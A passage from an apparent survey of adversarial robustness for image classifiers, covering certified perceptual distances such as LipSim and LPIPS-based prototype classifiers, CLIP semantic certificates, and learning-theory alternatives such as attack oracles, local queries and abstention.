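| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

DreamSim agreed with people most often on unaltered images, but it was much less robust than DINO. High agreement on ordinary images therefore poorly predicts agreement under attack. A score near zero means that the attacker can choose the answer almost every time, which is worse than a loss of information.

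### A distance that provably changes slowly

The last row of the table belongs to a distance with a proven limit on its change. Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from a network f with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so an ℓ2 change of size s in the image moves its embedding by at most s. They trained this network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet photographs and then adjusted it to NIGHT. The last step places each embedding on the sphere of radius 1, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

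d(x, x′) = 1 − f(x) · f(x′).

If an attacker adds δ to x, the distance changes by |(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(x′)|. Since f(x′) has length 1, this is at most the length of f(x + δ) − f(x), which is at most ‖δ‖₂. A distance of 0.3 therefore stays between 0.2 and 0.4 under any ℓ2 change of size 0.1.

The same reasoning certifies a choice between two variations x₀ and x₁. Let m be the gap between their distances from x. The choice cannot change while the ℓ2 change to x is smaller than

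m / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

This is the margin rule with a constant specific to the two variations. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.5 and the embeddings of the variations are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The general rule of Tsuzuku and colleagues gives only 0.1, because it uses the largest possible separation of the embeddings.

The proof also requires an embedding to have a length of at least 1 before the last step, because otherwise that step does not put it on the sphere. LipSim gives no answer for shorter embeddings. Ghazanfari and colleagues report that every image in NIGHT meets this condition. Every altered image within radius ε is guaranteed to meet it too if the original image's embedding has a length of at least 1 + ε before the last step, since the change can shorten the embedding by at most ε.

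The certified radii are small. The version of LipSim with the best certified score at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 matched people's choices on 82.9% of unaltered examples. It both matched them and had a large enough certificate on 66.4% at that radius, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. No radius can exceed 1, because m is the dot product of f(x), which has length 1, with f(x₀) − f(x₁). An ℓ2 change of 1 spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values changes each value by less than one grey level.

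The tested attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow. The version in the table has a certified score of only 11.2% at radius 0.42, but it agreed with people on 82.9% of choices after an attack of size 0.5. The true worst case lies between the damage these attacks did and the maximum the certificates allow.

LipSim's distance and two-way choice are proven stable under small ℓ2 changes, but its agreement with people has only been measured, on NIGHT. The stability is also a limitation. The distance between an image and its altered version is at most ‖δ‖₂²/2, so an ℓ2 change of 0.5 gives a distance of at most 0.125 even if it alters the true label. This may matter little for large photographs, since the label changes described earlier needed much bigger ℓ2 changes, such as 19 for the pineapple.

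### Certified balls measured in LPIPS

LipSim's certificates still limit the attacker by the ℓ2 norm. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) certifies a classifier against all changes within a given LPIPS distance, apparently for the first time. The classifier is the nearest-exemplar rule with the stored images replaced by prototypes, which are points in LPIPS feature space whose positions are learned in training.

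For an input x, let w⁺ be the nearest prototype of the predicted class and w⁻ the nearest prototype of any other class. The answer stays constant within an LPIPS distance of

[d(x, w⁻) − d(x, w⁺)] / 2.

This is the margin rule with a Lipschitz constant of 2, which follows from the triangle inequality. If the two distances are 0.9 and 0.4, the certified radius is 0.25.

Voráček and Hein improve this bound in two ways. First, they apply the formula that Wang, Liu and colleagues use for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which works here because LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between feature lists. With the same two distances and prototypes that are 1 apart, the formula gives a bound of (0.81 − 0.16)/2 = 0.325. Second, they use the fact that AlexNet's normalised features are nonnegative and have fixed lengths. Most points in feature space violate these conditions, so no image maps to them and the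 certificate can ignore them. Restricting the certificate to points that come from real images would improve the bound further, but is computationally intractable.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein's classifier labelled 80.3% of unaltered images correctly. An earlier prototype classifier that used Euclidean distance between pixels reached 48.6%, and the difference gives an idea of how much AlexNet's features contribute. Voráček and Hein's classifier had a certified accuracy of 40.5%, which they compare with the 9.8% accuracy that remained when Laidlaw and colleagues attacked their own network. That network labelled 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, and its 9.8% accuracy under attack is not guaranteed.

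The result is far worse under ordinary norms. Accuracy under attack was 49% for ℓ∞ changes of size 1/255 and 0% for those of size 8/255. For ℓ2 changes, it was 51% at size 0.14 and 0% at size 1. These results are consistent with the certificate. As the attacks on LPIPS showed, a faint change to the pixels can have a large LPIPS distance, so it can lie outside the certified ball.

Voráček and Hein conclude that it is an open question whether robustness under LPIPS carries over to other kinds of change. The success of perceptual adversarial training on unseen attacks may come more from how the network trains than from the shape of LPIPS balls.

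These proofs show that the classifier's answer is constant within an LPIPS ball. They do not show that the ball has a single true label, and the evidence for that is correlations between LPIPS and human judgements. LPIPS also changes gradually with the pixels, so it cannot be perfectly aligned, by the earlier argument about continuous distances.

### Certificates for changes described in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness entirely in the embedding space of CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into embeddings of length 1. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the phrase, such as "a photo of a gyoza", whose embedding is nearest to the picture's. This is the nearest-exemplar rule again, with a phrase as the exemplar of each class.

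To describe a change of shape, they take the embeddings of two phrases, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The two embeddings span a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane by an angle φ and leaves the rest unchanged. The lead of one label over another is then

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C depend on the image and the phrases. Setting this formula to zero gives the exact angles at which the answer can change. For one picture of a gyoza, the answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way towards "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

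The certificate proves only that CLIP's answer is constant along part of a curve in embedding space. The points on the curve may not correspond to real pictures of increasingly triangular gyoza, and people might stop calling them gyoza.

Yang and colleagues address part of this gap by assuming that the embeddings of any matching image and text are at most a misalignment budget δ apart. Every embedding within δ of a point on the curve then gets the same label as that point, as long as the top label's score there exceeds each other label's score by more than δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings.

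However, the user chooses δ. Yang and colleagues tried a range of values, because estimating the true misalignment would require more human annotation. The condition is demanding, as a short calculation that is not from their paper shows. Each embedding has length 1, so a label's lead cannot exceed the distance between the two labels' embeddings, and no certificate is possible unless δ is below 1. Two embeddings of length 1 are less than 1 apart only if their cosine is above 0.5, so the assumption requires a cosine above 0.5 for every matching image and text.

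They also compared the curves with sequences of images in which the attribute really changes. They measured the fraction of each curve and each sequence over which CLIP's answer stayed the same, then took the difference between the two. On generated images, the average difference was at most 9.6 percentage points when only text defined the change. For photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, it was 26.8 points.

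A simpler method that interpolates between two images usually did worse, but not always. For aircraft backgrounds, its difference was 13.0 points, compared with 14.9 for the text-based method. These figures do not measure agreement with people either. Image-generating language models produced the artificial sequences, and the model under test helped order the real photographs.

### Certificates from the shape of the data

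Another approach uses the way a pretrained network arranges its embeddings. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a robust version of CLIP so that the embeddings of each class roughly follow an ellipsoid-shaped Gaussian distribution. Fitting a centre and a covariance matrix to each class gives it its own Mahalanobis distance, computed on embeddings instead of pixels. A new image gets the label of the class with the smallest squared distance, after corrections for the ellipsoid's size and the frequency of the class.

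Let m be the lead of the winning class. Let 2c be the largest slope, at the image's embedding, of its lead over any rival, and let λ describe how much the curvature of the boundaries can speed up the loss of the lead. In embedding space, the answer stays constant within a radius of

m / (c + √(c² + λm)).

For m = 4 and c = 3, the radius is about 0.67 if λ = 0 and 0.5 if λ = 4.

Turning this into a radius for the image requires a limit on how fast the embedding can change as the pixels change. If the encoder, the network that computes the embedding, moves it by at most 2 units per unit of pixel change near the image, an embedding radius of 0.5 becomes an image radius of 0.25. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate this rate with a method called CLEVER, which samples slopes and can miss the steepest one. If the true rate were 4, the image radius would be 0.125, and the claimed certificate would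 be wrong. The image radius is therefore an estimate, and only the embedding-space part of the certificate is proved.

With that caveat, the results on CIFAR-10 are high for ℓ2 changes:

| Method | No change | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian ellipsoids on embeddings | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Best of the compared methods at each size | 86.2% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

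On ImageNet, the ellipsoid method reached 45.7% at a radius of 1, compared with 67.0% for the best competitor, which removes noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The competitor takes about 36 minutes per image, while the ellipsoid method takes under three.

The embeddings need not follow the Gaussian mixture exactly. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the distribution of the embeddings differs from the fitted mixture by a KL divergence of ε, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than under the mixture. For ε = 0.005 this is five percentage points, but for ε = 2 it is 100, so the bound no longer guarantees any accuracy. In 512 independent dimensions, a divergence of 0.004 in each adds up to more than 2.

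This assumption concerns how often the classifier is right. The guarantee that its answer stays constant around a given image does not depend on the assumption, because the radius formula holds for any fixed set of ellipsoids. That guarantee still covers an ℓ2 ball in the pixels, so learning improves the classifier without changing the attacker's budget, as with the robustly trained Mahalanobis distances.

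### Success on average and in the worst case

Learned distances work well in many applications. Face-recognition systems use them to compare photographs, and DreamSim uses one to find similar pictures in a collection. If nobody is trying to fool the system, average agreement with people is what matters, and 96% agreement is very good. A distance can also improve training without being aligned, as the gains reported by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Addepalli and colleagues show. On this view, practical systems do not have to meet the standard in Lemma 4, and much of the learning has already been done by pretraining on large collections of images.

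The worst-case objection to neural perceptual distances is that a certificate must hold for every input in a ball, and an attacker looks for the inputs on which the distance is wrong. Some ordinary applications have the same problem. For example, similarity measures already help detect copyright infringement, and uploaders of copied images have a reason to search for changes that hide the match.

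A distance that ordered 99% of inputs correctly against each rival class, even under attacks of size 8/255, would have been a large advance in robust classification too. With ten classes, the earlier bound for the nearest-exemplar rule limits the error to 9%, so the classifier would resist the attack on at least 91% of inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues, from 2024, resisted attacks of that size on about 74%.

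## Can other assumptions replace an aligned distance?

With an aligned distance, a learner would know which alterations to each input keep its label. Researchers have tried to supply part of that knowledge through a list of harmless transformations, a program that finds attacks, or a person who answers questions, among other means. They have also studied classifiers that may decline to answer and attackers with limited computing power. These approaches do not contradict Lemma 4, because each either adds information about the oracle or does not require a correct answer on every input.

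### Transformations that keep the label

A slightly rotated 7 is still a 7, and data augmentation uses this kind of knowledge by training on transformed copies of each image. In their attack on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees and shifts of up to 6 pixels. In steps of one degree and one pixel, that makes 41 × 13 × 13 = 6,929 versions of each image, so the 60,000 training images yield more than 400 million labelled images without any extra labelling.

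The designer must already know something about the classes to tell which transformations are harmless. Rotating a digit by 20 degrees is safe, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9. In the artificial task of Tramèr and colleagues, the first feature, x₁, alone determines the label, and a designer who knows this can randomise all the other features during training. The overly robust feature x₂ then predicts the label no better than chance, so the learner has to use x₁.

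For MNIST, they trained networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts the image, then changes each pixel by up to ε, for values of ε up to 0.4. The networks reached lower robust accuracy as ε grew. Most of the tidied digits in MNIST are far enough from digits of other classes that balls of radius 0.4 around them do not overlap, but rotated and shifted copies can come closer to digits of another class. Training then fails visibly, which is a useful warning, instead of producing a robust classifier with the wrong invariances.

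On the digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.4, networks trained with augmentation agreed with people more often than those trained without it. But when the training budget was large, even the networks trained with augmentation agreed with people less often than an undefended network, which matched them on 51% of these images. Rotations and shifts are only two of the many ways a digit can vary.

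### Learning the transformations from pairs

Some harmless changes, such as a change of lighting, are hard to define mathematically but easy to record. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn a perturbation set from pairs of original and altered images. Nobody has to label the pairs, because two images of the same scene under different lamps have the same label.

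Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. An encoder receives both images and summarises the change in a short list of numbers, the code z.
2. A generator g receives the original image and the code, and reconstructs the altered image.
3. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a distribution that a further network predicts from the original alone.

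After the codes are rescaled, the perturbation set of x is all images g(z, x) where z has Euclidean length at most ε. Existing methods for ℓ2 balls, including certification by randomized smoothing, can then work on the codes instead of the pixels.

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained model nearly reproduces each real alteration. Suppose the average squared reconstruction error for a pair is e, and a ball of radius r contains a fraction 1 − α of a standard normal distribution of codes. Then some code within a somewhat larger radius reproduces the altered image with a squared error of at most e/(1 − α). If e = 0.09 and 1 − α = 0.9, the error is at most 0.1.

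The required increase in the radius depends on the KL divergence between the codes the encoder produces and those predicted from the original alone. For a model of common image corruptions on CIFAR-10, this divergence averaged 69.3. By the theorem's formula, that adds at least √(2 × 69.3), or about 11.8, to the radius. The largest radius in the experiments was 10.2, so the theorem does not cover the sets that Wong and Kolter used. The support for those sets is empirical. The model reproduced corrupted test images with a low average error.

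A certificate requires that the set contain no image with a different label, which the theorem does not guarantee. Containing every real alteration is not enough, because the set of all possible images does that too. Wong and Kolter also bound the average error over random codes, but an attacker can look for a code with an unusually large error.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used 12 corruptions, such as fog and blur. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, on corrupted test images, and under attacks that search the learned set within each of two radii.

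| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| With the recorded corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Against attacks from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Wong and Kolter compare the 66% at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on the recorded corruptions, but the 17.8% is for radius 10.2. The attacks search the same set that the last method used in training, which favours that method. Its higher accuracy on real corruptions is a more independent sign that the learned set is useful.

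The gain was less clear for lighting. Wong and Kolter trained networks to identify the materials in pictures of a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Training against the learned set, rather than on the photographs themselves, raised accuracy under attack at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy on real changes of lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

### A complete list of alterations

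Suppose the designer can list every permitted alteration of each training input, and that some classifier in a known class labels all of them correctly. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* then builds a robust classifier from an ordinary learner by boosting:

1. Add all altered versions of the training inputs to the data, each with the label of its original.
2. Give every version the same weight, draw a random sample and train the ordinary learner on it.
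3. Lower the weight of the versions that the resulting classifier labels correctly, and train again on a new sample.
4. After enough rounds, let all the classifiers vote.

If each classifier errs on at most a third of the total weight, 112 ln N rounds are enough to make at least five ninths of the votes correct on every one of the N versions. To make the robustness carry over to new inputs, the full method nests one such loop inside another, so the number of calls to the ordinary learner grows with the square of log|U|, where |U| is the number of permitted alterations per input. The proven minimum number of calls grows with log|U|. The number of training examples does not depend on |U|.

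The number of calls to the learner grows only with the logarithm of N, the total number of altered images, so it stays manageable even for very large sets. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, each pixel of a black-and-white digit can take 77 values, so the image has about 10¹⁴⁷⁹ altered versions. For 60,000 such images, 112 ln N is about 383,000 rounds. But every round has to update the weights of all these versions, which no computer can do, so the reduction leaves the search through the perturbation set unsolved.

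### An attack procedure in place of a definition

Nobody can list the images that people would find indistinguishable from a given photograph. Instead of such a list, *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives the learner an attack procedure. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled input, and the procedure either confirms that the classifier is correct on every permitted alteration of the input or returns an alteration that the classifier gets wrong. Unlike the designer studied by Döttling and colleagues, who learns the distance only after training, this learner sees attacks during training and can use them to correct the classifier.

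The simplest method goes through the training inputs in turn, corrects the classifier after each successful attack, and stops after a full pass without one. The number of corrections is at most the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. For a finite class, this dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers. A learner can stay within this bound by predicting with the majority vote of the classifiers that fit all the answers so far, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

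A threshold rule labels a number "positive" if it lies above some threshold. If computers store the numbers in 32 bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible thresholds, and the learner makes at most 32 mistakes. With 1,000 training inputs, the method then finishes within 33 passes, or 33,000 calls to the attack procedure. With exact real numbers, there is no limit on mistakes, because the opponent can always pick a number between the largest known negative and the smallest known positive and declare the learner's answer wrong. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class can be learned from an attack procedure, for every perturbation set, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Threshold rules on the real numbers have infinite Littlestone dimension, even though they are among the easiest rules to learn in the ordinary sense.

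The simplest method needs a number of examples proportional to the Littlestone dimension. For another method, the number of examples depends only on the VC dimension D and the dual VC dimension D*, but the bound on its number of calls contains a factor of at least 2 to the power D²D*². If both dimensions are 3, this factor is at least 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, a simple method based on weighted votes guarantees a robust error of at most about twice the lowest in the class.

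The attack procedure must search only alterations that keep the label. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to build the perturbation set into the procedure, and that a perfect search is usually intractable even for simple sets. If the procedure returns an image whose true label has changed, the learner trains on it with the original image's label and learns a wrong answer.

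They also consider an ordinary attacker who may miss some weaknesses. The learner sees each successful attack with its correct label and updates the classifier. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension of the class, however long the attacker keeps trying and whatever the perturbation set is.

This bound is small even for the cryptographic tasks described earlier. If a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key determines the labels, there are 2¹²⁸ candidate rules, so at most 128 attacks can succeed. To achieve this bound, however, the learner would have to take a majority vote among all keys that fit the answers so far, and this computation between attacks, rather than the number of attacks, makes the tasks hard.

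### A known family of perturbation sets

A designer may know the right kind of distance but not the right radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) assumes that the true perturbation set belongs to a family that the learner knows. The balls of all radii under a given norm form such a family. This family is totally ordered because the larger of two balls around an input contains the smaller.

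If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust for the true radius, labelled examples alone are enough to learn robustly for any totally ordered family and any class of finite VC dimension. The learner picks the largest radius at which some classifier makes no robust error on the training data. The true radius cannot be larger than this, so that classifier also makes no robust error on the training data at the true radius.

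*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that the closest MNIST training digits with different labels are about 0.74 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so this rule could choose a radius of up to about 0.37. If the true radius is smaller, the classifier would be accurate within it, as the theorem guarantees, but would also be constant on larger balls, some of which contain digits with other labels. The rule therefore encourages the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found. The theorem allows this because it covers only errors inside the true perturbation sets.

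Labelled examples are no longer enough if no classifier is perfectly robust. Suppose 60% of inputs are the number 0, labelled "negative", and 40% are the number 1, labelled "positive". The data look the same whether the radius is 0.1 or 1.

- At radius 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 makes no robust errors, while any classifier that labels 1 "negative" has a robust error of at least 40%.
- At radius 1, the ball around 0 contains 1. A classifier that labels 1 "positive" therefore has a robust error of at least 60%, while one that labels everything "negative" has only 40%.

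Whatever label the learner gives to 1, its robust error is at least 20 percentage points above the minimum for one of the two radii.

An attack procedure resolves the ambiguity by revealing which alterations the attacker can make. Lechner and colleagues prove that it makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable for a totally ordered family of perturbation sets, whether or not a perfectly robust classifier exists. The result also holds for finite unions of such families, such as all ℓ2 balls together with all ℓ∞ balls. Threshold rules on the real numbers are therefore learnable under these conditions, although an attack procedure alone cannot make them learnable for every perturbation set.

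### Asking for labels near the training data

The methods described so far treat the original input's label as correct for every permitted alteration. A learner could instead ask the oracle for the true labels. The distance then only has to limit what the attacker can do, so a ball may contain inputs with different true labels. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies this approach under the exact-in-the-ball definition of error.

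Gourdeau and colleagues restrict the questions to inputs near the training data, because people cannot answer questions about arbitrary inputs. They cite a 1992 experiment in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the characters looked meaningless to those people, which puts them in the garbage class in the terms used here.

Asking for the labels of single nearby inputs does not help with learning monotone conjunctions, the rules that require all bits in some set to be 1. In the earlier example, where the rule requires 40 of 1,000 bits and the attacker may flip 20, a random input often has a positive input within reach, but the learner does not know which of the roughly 500 zeros to change. If it changes 20 of them at random and asks for the label, the chance of a positive answer is about 1 in 10³⁵, so practically every answer is "negative"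 and carries no information. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, on uniformly random inputs, the total number of examples and questions must grow exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip.

The strategy described earlier for learning such a rule with 1,000 questions starts from the input in which every bit is 1. That input is about 500 flips away from typical training data, so the strategy needs labels for arbitrary inputs, not just those inside the balls.

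Gourdeau and colleagues therefore propose a more powerful question, the local equivalence query. The learner submits a classifier and a training input and asks whether the classifier is right everywhere within a given radius. If not, it receives an input in the ball that the classifier gets wrong. A standard elimination method then learns monotone conjunctions:

1. Start with the rule that requires all 1,000 bits to be 1.
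2. Ask about the current rule at each training input.
3. After a counterexample, drop every required bit that is 0 in it, and ask again.

The current rule always requires at least the bits that the true rule requires, so its only possible error is to reject a positive input. Each counterexample removes at least one unnecessary bit, which limits their number to 1,000. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ monotone conjunctions, so by the standard PAC bound, about 70,000 training inputs are enough, for any data distribution, to get a robust error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

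The radius of the questions must match the attacker's budget. If it is smaller, two rules can agree on everything the learner can ask about and still disagree on inputs the attacker can reach. Gourdeau and colleagues show that, for many classes of rules, no learner can then succeed on every data distribution, regardless of the number of examples. For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, they bound the number of questions only for attackers with limited precision. Without that limit, a learner can again make unlimited mistakes on threshold rules.

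Answering an equivalence query requires searching a whole ball for disagreements with the true labels. The researcher who altered digits by hand for Tramèr and colleagues did roughly this. A learner would need such a search for each training image and again after every correction. A search that finds nothing does not prove the ball is free of errors.

### Random counterexamples

Users who report mistakes give a designer a different kind of counterexample. *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) assumes that each counterexample is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. This speeds up learning because every example reveals a mistake, whereas if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred ordinary random examples does.

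Ideally, a learner would collect enough mistakes to train a helper that is right on at least half of the remaining errors, and use the helper only on those. Each round would halve the error, so seven rounds would reduce it by a factor of 128. But the learner does not know which new inputs the classifier gets wrong. If it did, it could reverse those answers. Głuch and Urbanke instead use a modified majority vote that limits how far either answer can lead, so that later classifiers can still change the result.

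For a class of VC dimension d, an error of ε and a fixed level of confidence, Głuch and Urbanke's method needs on the order of d·(log₂(1/ε))⁹ counterexamples, compared with d/ε random examples in ordinary learning. The improvement is exponential, but ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only for errors below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. At ε = 0.01, the ninth power is about 25 million, while 1/ε is 100. Głuch and Urbanke suspect that d·log(1/ε) counterexamples are enough. At ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying d would then be about 7, compared with 100 for random examples.

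Either way, the theorem concerns ordinary error, which does not count an altered digit that never occurs in the data, even if an attacker could easily produce it. These counterexamples therefore do not help justify a certificate.

### Declining to answer

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) places no limit on how far an attacker may move an input. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen. It returns a classifier that may abstain, but rarely does so on ordinary inputs, and that gives few wrong answers on the batch. Instead of a distance, the guarantee requires the true labelling to belong to a known class of finite VC dimension.

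Threshold rules show how abstaining can make a distance unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 training inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The classifier answers only where all thresholds that fit the data give the same label, so it abstains between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. This gap contains about 0.2% of ordinary inputs on average. Everywhere else the answer is always correct, even for inputs far outside the range of the data, because the true threshold is one of those that fit the data.

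This works because the thresholds that fit the data disagree only in a narrow gap. In richer classes, classifiers that fit the same data may disagree almost everywhere, and a learner that followed this rule would abstain on nearly every input. A learner that knows the test batch has to handle disagreements only on those inputs. But it must wait for the batch, which is possible for a mail filter but not for a car classifying street scenes. Montasser and colleagues also point out that the classifier may abstain on most of the altered inputs, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can still succeed.

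Lechner and colleagues do not need the test inputs. They let the learner abstain on altered inputs but count abstaining on unaltered ones as an error. Suppose the attacker uses either some ℓ2 ball or some ℓ∞ ball, and a perfectly robust classifier exists for that ball. The learner trains one classifier for each kind of ball and answers only when the two agree. If each classifier has a robust error of at most 1% for the balls it was trained on, then on at least 98% of inputs the combination answers correctly when there is no attack and either answers correctly or abstains when there is one. For classes of classifiers whose region of disagreement shrinks quickly with more data, such as thresholds, abstaining works for every family of perturbation sets.

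Lechner and colleagues show that for some families of perturbation sets, a learner that may abstain succeeds from examples alone, while no learner can succeed without abstaining, even with a perfect attack procedure. Tramèr's reduction seems to suggest that abstaining gains little, since it turns any detector into a classifier for half the radius by an intractable search. The two results are compatible because that search covers a ball around the altered input, which requires a known distance, and Lechner and colleagues' learner does not know which perturbation set is the true one.

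### Attackers with limited computing power

Cryptography protects messages against attackers with limited computing power, and the same idea might protect classifiers. According to Głuch and Urbanke, Garg and colleagues (2020) found learning tasks in which an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds but every polynomial-time attacker fails.

Digital signatures show how such a gap can arise. A camera signs each image with a secret key, and the classifier checks the signature and rejects any image that fails. Changing the image without being caught requires a new valid signature, which an attacker with unlimited time could compute but a realistic one could not. This scheme needs no distance and no knowledge of which changes keep the label, but it needs a trusted sender to sign every input before an attacker can reach it. It therefore cannot protect a system that photographs a street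 sign after someone has put a sticker on it. The classifier also rejects images altered in harmless ways, such as by compression.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved a barrier for data drawn from a product distribution, meaning that its n features are independent. If a classifier errs on a constant share of such inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can make it misclassify most inputs by changing on the order of √n features. For example, suppose the inputs are 1,000 random bits and the classifier errs exactly when at least 537 bits are 1, which happens about 1% of the time. About half of all inputs have at least 500 ones, so changing at most 37 zeros to ones raises the error from 1% to about 50%. The theorem covers every set of errors of that size, including those where the attack is less obvious than in this example.

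The barrier does not apply to signed images, because a signature depends on the rest of the input. It does not apply directly to photographs either, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. But any defence that relies on the attacker's limited computing power must either use such dependence or reduce the ordinary error to close to zero.

Głuch and Urbanke propose relying on an attacker's limited ability to learn. An attacker who has a nearly perfect classifier can compare it with the target and look for the nearest input on which the two differ. To exclude this, they assume that the attacker cannot learn the task to error ε from the number of examples in their theorem. The designer runs their learning method with the attacker as the source of counterexamples. With probability at least 2/3, either the method reaches error ε or the attacker at some point fails to supply random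 counterexamples as the theorem requires. They argue that, under the assumption, the attacker must fail against at least one of the classifiers it is given.

An attacker can fail to supply random counterexamples and still fool the classifier, for example by returning the same misclassified image every time or one that never occurs in ordinary data. The designer also does not find out which classifier caused the attacker to fail. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that their result provides no provable defence for real systems.

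### What each approach must know about the oracle

| Approach | What it must know about the true labels | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Some transformations that never change them | Other harmless changes remain uncovered |
| Learned perturbation sets | Pairs of inputs that share a label | The learned set may contain other labels |
| Reduction to ordinary learners | All permitted alterations of each training input, which must keep its label | The list is too long to process |
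| Attack procedure | The same, built into the procedure | The search is usually intractable, and the Littlestone dimension must be finite |
| Known family of perturbation sets | A family that contains the true set | Needs a perfectly robust classifier or an attack procedure |
| Local equivalence queries | The label of every input within the attacker's reach of the training data | Someone has to search each ball |
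| Random counterexamples | Which ordinary inputs the classifier gets wrong | No protection against unusual inputs |
| Abstaining, with the test inputs known | A class of finite VC dimension that contains the true labelling | The classifier may reject most altered inputs |
| Signed inputs | Nothing beyond what ordinary training needs | Needs a trusted sender and rejects harmless changes |
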